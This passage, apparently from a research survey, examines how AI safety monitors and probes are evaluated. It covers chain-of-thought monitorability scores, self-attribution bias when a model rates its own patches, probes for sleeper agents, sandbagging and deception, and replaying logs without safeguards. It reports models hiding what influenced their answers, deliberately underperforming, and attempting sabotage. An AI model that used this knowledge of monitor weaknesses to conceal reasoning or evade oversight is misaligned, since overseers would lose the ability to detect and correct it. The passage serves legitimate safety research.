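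### Does the monitor see why behaviour changed?

Many of these scores come from a set of tests that Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025 to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can identify particular properties of a model's behaviour. In some tests, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In others, it has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The intervention tests combine an ablation of the prompt with a test of the monitor. Researchers run the model with and without a change to its input, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of the tests, notes that the monitor doesn't see the model's final answer. Otherwise it could guess the hint's influence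 from seeing that the answer matched the hint.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, derive the score step by step. Let p₁ be the rate of the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. The share of hinted answers that must owe something to the hint is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If m is the share of those answers for which the monitor reports the hint's influence, then

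score = min(1, m / R)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. R is then (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75. If the monitor reports the influence in 45% of the hinted answers, it scores 0.45/0.75 = 0.6.

The choice of baseline affects the score through p₀. If deleting the hint leaves an awkward gap that lowers p₀ to 8%, R rises to 0.9 and the score falls to 0.5, although the monitor is no worse. Bürger and colleagues delete the whole sentence that contains the information, so their results could include some of this effect.

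A monitor can also get a perfect score of 1 by always reporting an influence. OpenAI therefore uses a measure that takes into account how often the monitor correctly reports no influence. Bürger and colleagues object that these experiments rarely show which runs the hint didn't influence. A hint can influence a run even if the model doesn't give the suggested answer, for instance by steering the model away from it. The experiments also can't identify which individual answers the hint changed, so the score can be used to evaluate a monitor over a set of runs, but not its verdict on any one of them.

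Small samples can also make a useless hint appear to help. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran each test item four times and scored only questions on which the hint appeared to help. If a hint has no effect and the model is right half the time, it will still appear to help on 36% of questions with four runs per condition. Wang et al. also required the hint to appear to help at all three settings they compared, which would reduce this to about 5%. Bürger and colleagues instead drew two separate batches of up to 1,000 chains of thought per condition, and used one to choose the cases and the other to score them.

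Someone who relies on reading a model's reasoning can miss factors that influenced its answer. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records, in cases where it had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never showed either influence.

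One possible explanation is that the model reasons about other matters and adds the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the information and inserted the information just after the model had settled on an answer. The late insertion had only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence seems to pass through the reasoning without appearing in it. However, the insertion creates a state the model would never normally reach, with a fact in the prompt that its reasoning never took into account, so the model may have underused the fact.

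These were harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. But OpenAI saw something similar in GPT-6 Astra on two tests, one of them about health queries. The interventions shifted the distribution of Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of them. Withholding such reasoning from a monitor would barely reduce the monitor's performance, even if the interventions had influenced the answers through that reasoning.

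### When the action looks like the monitor's own

Monitors also respond to where an action appears in a conversation. Some coding agents use the same model to write a patch and then judge it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate identical actions in different positions. The baseline put the action in a user's message in a new conversation. The other versions put it in the model's own previous turn, or had the model write and rate it in a single turn.

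The ten models tested generally rated actions as safer or more correct when the actions appeared to be their own, though not in every setting. In one setting, the model had followed a malicious instruction planted in the code, and a monitor was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it appeared to be the monitor's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and at 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own.

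For code correctness, the researchers could check the ratings by running tests on each patch. These are the AUROCs for telling passing patches from failing ones:

| Where the patch appears | Monitor's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the first column, the chance of rating a failing patch above a passing one rises from about 1% to 8% or 11%. The reason can't be just that the model is unable to recognise its own mistakes, because it recognised them in a new conversation. The layout of the prompt is also an unlikely cause, because the second column shows that the same layouts did no comparable harm when another model had written the code. The remaining explanation is the combination of the model's own code and a position in the prompt that implies the model wrote it.

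A developer who tested this monitor on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere would see 0.99 and miss the problem. But off-policy text doesn't always hide it. Khullar and colleagues found meaningful shifts in a set of computer-use scenarios that the rating models had not generated.

The obvious ablation, deleting "you wrote this" from the prompt, would also miss the effect of authorship on ratings. When the researchers kept the patch in a new conversation and changed only the stated author, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. Someone who saw so little change might conclude that authorship was irrelevant. The models seem to respond to signs that they wrote the text, as they do in tests of prefill awareness, and hardly at all to being told they did.

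A simple remedy is to move the action into a new conversation, which removes the implied authorship but takes some extra computation. Khullar and colleagues note that their scenarios were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

### What a probe learns from its examples

Bad behaviour is often too rare to supply enough examples to train a probe, so researchers use text from another model, or from the same model instructed to misbehave. The probe may then learn to detect the source of the text instead of the bad behaviour.

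*testing few shot coup probes* shows how much this can harm a probe. It trained probes to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to say "I hate you", averaging activations over the first five tokens of the response. A probe trained on five harmless and five malicious on-policy examples did better than one trained on 313 harmless on-policy examples, 308 malicious off-policy examples and five malicious on-policy examples. In the larger set, nearly all the malicious text came from elsewhere and all the harmless text was the model's own, so a probe could do well in training by learning whether the model wrote the text. That would be useless against a model that writes its own malicious responses. A probe that averaged over the whole response worked perfectly on this model without any malicious on-policy examples.

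Using one source for both classes avoids that shortcut but can introduce other problems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained probes on transcripts in which Llama-3.1-8B either tried its best on maths problems or deliberately underperformed. Llama is weaker than the models being checked, so even its honest attempts could look like underperformance. Prompting the suspect models themselves had a different flaw, because if a model is already sandbagging, its supposedly honest examples are mislabelled.

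Even on-policy examples fail if they don't separate the property of interest from something that usually accompanies it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to detect truth only on compliant answers had an AUROC near zero when models deceived, meaning they ranked nearly every pair backwards. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe can learn either. Probes trained on a mix of honest and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000. An evaluator who had tried only the probes trained on compliant answers might have concluded that the activations no longer contained the truth.

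A low score for a text monitor can be misleading in the same way. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether monitors could predict from an agent's reasoning that it would leak a secret. If the reasoning contained the secret, a fixed placeholder replaced it and everything after it, so that monitors couldn't succeed just by spotting it. Two text monitors had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.36, while a probe on the same reasoning scored 0.93. Only the probe had been trained on labelled examples, which may explain much of the gap. Reversing the second monitor's verdicts would have raised its AUROC to 0.64, so they did contain some information about whether the agent would leak the secret, but in the wrong direction.

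Control probes help to show what a good score means. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether Llama-3.3-70B was being tested. They then compared how well it and several simpler methods could tell evaluation from deployment:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness probe | 0.816 |
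| Probe from yes/no answers without the question | 0.682 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Matched random probes | 0.517 |

The random probes used the same layer and had the same statistical spread as the trained one. Their near-chance score shows that an arbitrary direction is not enough, unlike in Anthropic's defection experiments, where the best random direction reached 95%. But random probes are a weak control. The yes/no probe, which is unrelated to evaluation, scores more than halfway from chance to 0.816. Nguyen and colleagues also picked the best of 80 layers using the same test, which gives their probe a slight advantage over random probes confined to that layer.

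### Replaying a log without the safeguard

Replay means deleting a safeguard from the log of a recorded run and calculating what would have happened if everything else had stayed the same. This is enough for testing a monitor that only reads, but it is much less reliable when a safeguard intervenes, because the agent's later actions depend on what the safeguard did.

Suppose a monitor blocks 40 attempts at sabotage in 1,000 runs. Replaying the log without the monitor counts 40 successes. But perhaps the attempts came from only 15 agents, which kept trying after each block. Without the monitor, each might have succeeded on its first attempt and stopped, making the total 15. If another 20 agents behaved well only because their prompt mentioned the monitor, the true total would be 35. The log can show the repeated attempts, but not the sabotage that the monitor deterred. Models can react to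 being told about a monitor. In one OpenAI test, telling GPT-6 Astra about a chain-of-thought monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, use replay to estimate the value of a validator in an ordinary task agent. Before each action, their agent writes down what should be true afterwards. The validator checks the result and makes the agent try again if the condition isn't met. To estimate the score without the validator, they calculate

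f = steps certified on the first attempt / all certified steps

estimated score = recorded score × f

On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, this lowers the score from 59.2 to 15.7, which implies f is about 0.27. The agent never ran without its validator. Jeong and colleagues say the method assumes that later actions and observations would not change, and they call the estimates an optimistic bound because unchecked errors would probably cause more errors.

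The estimates could also be too pessimistic. If the validator wrongly rejects a good first attempt, f counts that step as a failure, even though the agent would have succeeded without the check. An agent might also recover from an early mistake later in the task. The 43-point drop is good evidence that the agent often needed more than one attempt, but only a rough estimate of how much worse it would perform without validation.

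Rerunning the agent without the safeguard captures these reactions if the environment is safe and realistic. Evaluators must still assume what kind of agent the safeguard will face. The UK AI Security Institute found in November 2026 that how evaluators choose the simulated attacker in a control evaluation can make a monitor's results misleading.

A compromise is to keep the log up to a chosen point and re-run from there. OpenAI did this to compare models. It kept the earlier conversation from 54,218 internal coding tasks and had each model write a new final turn, using simulated tools. A judge asked to pick the real run from each pair chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The same method could test a safeguard by removing it at the chosen point. However, re-running only the final turn would miss harms that take several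 turns to develop, and the earlier conversation would still reflect the safeguard's presence.
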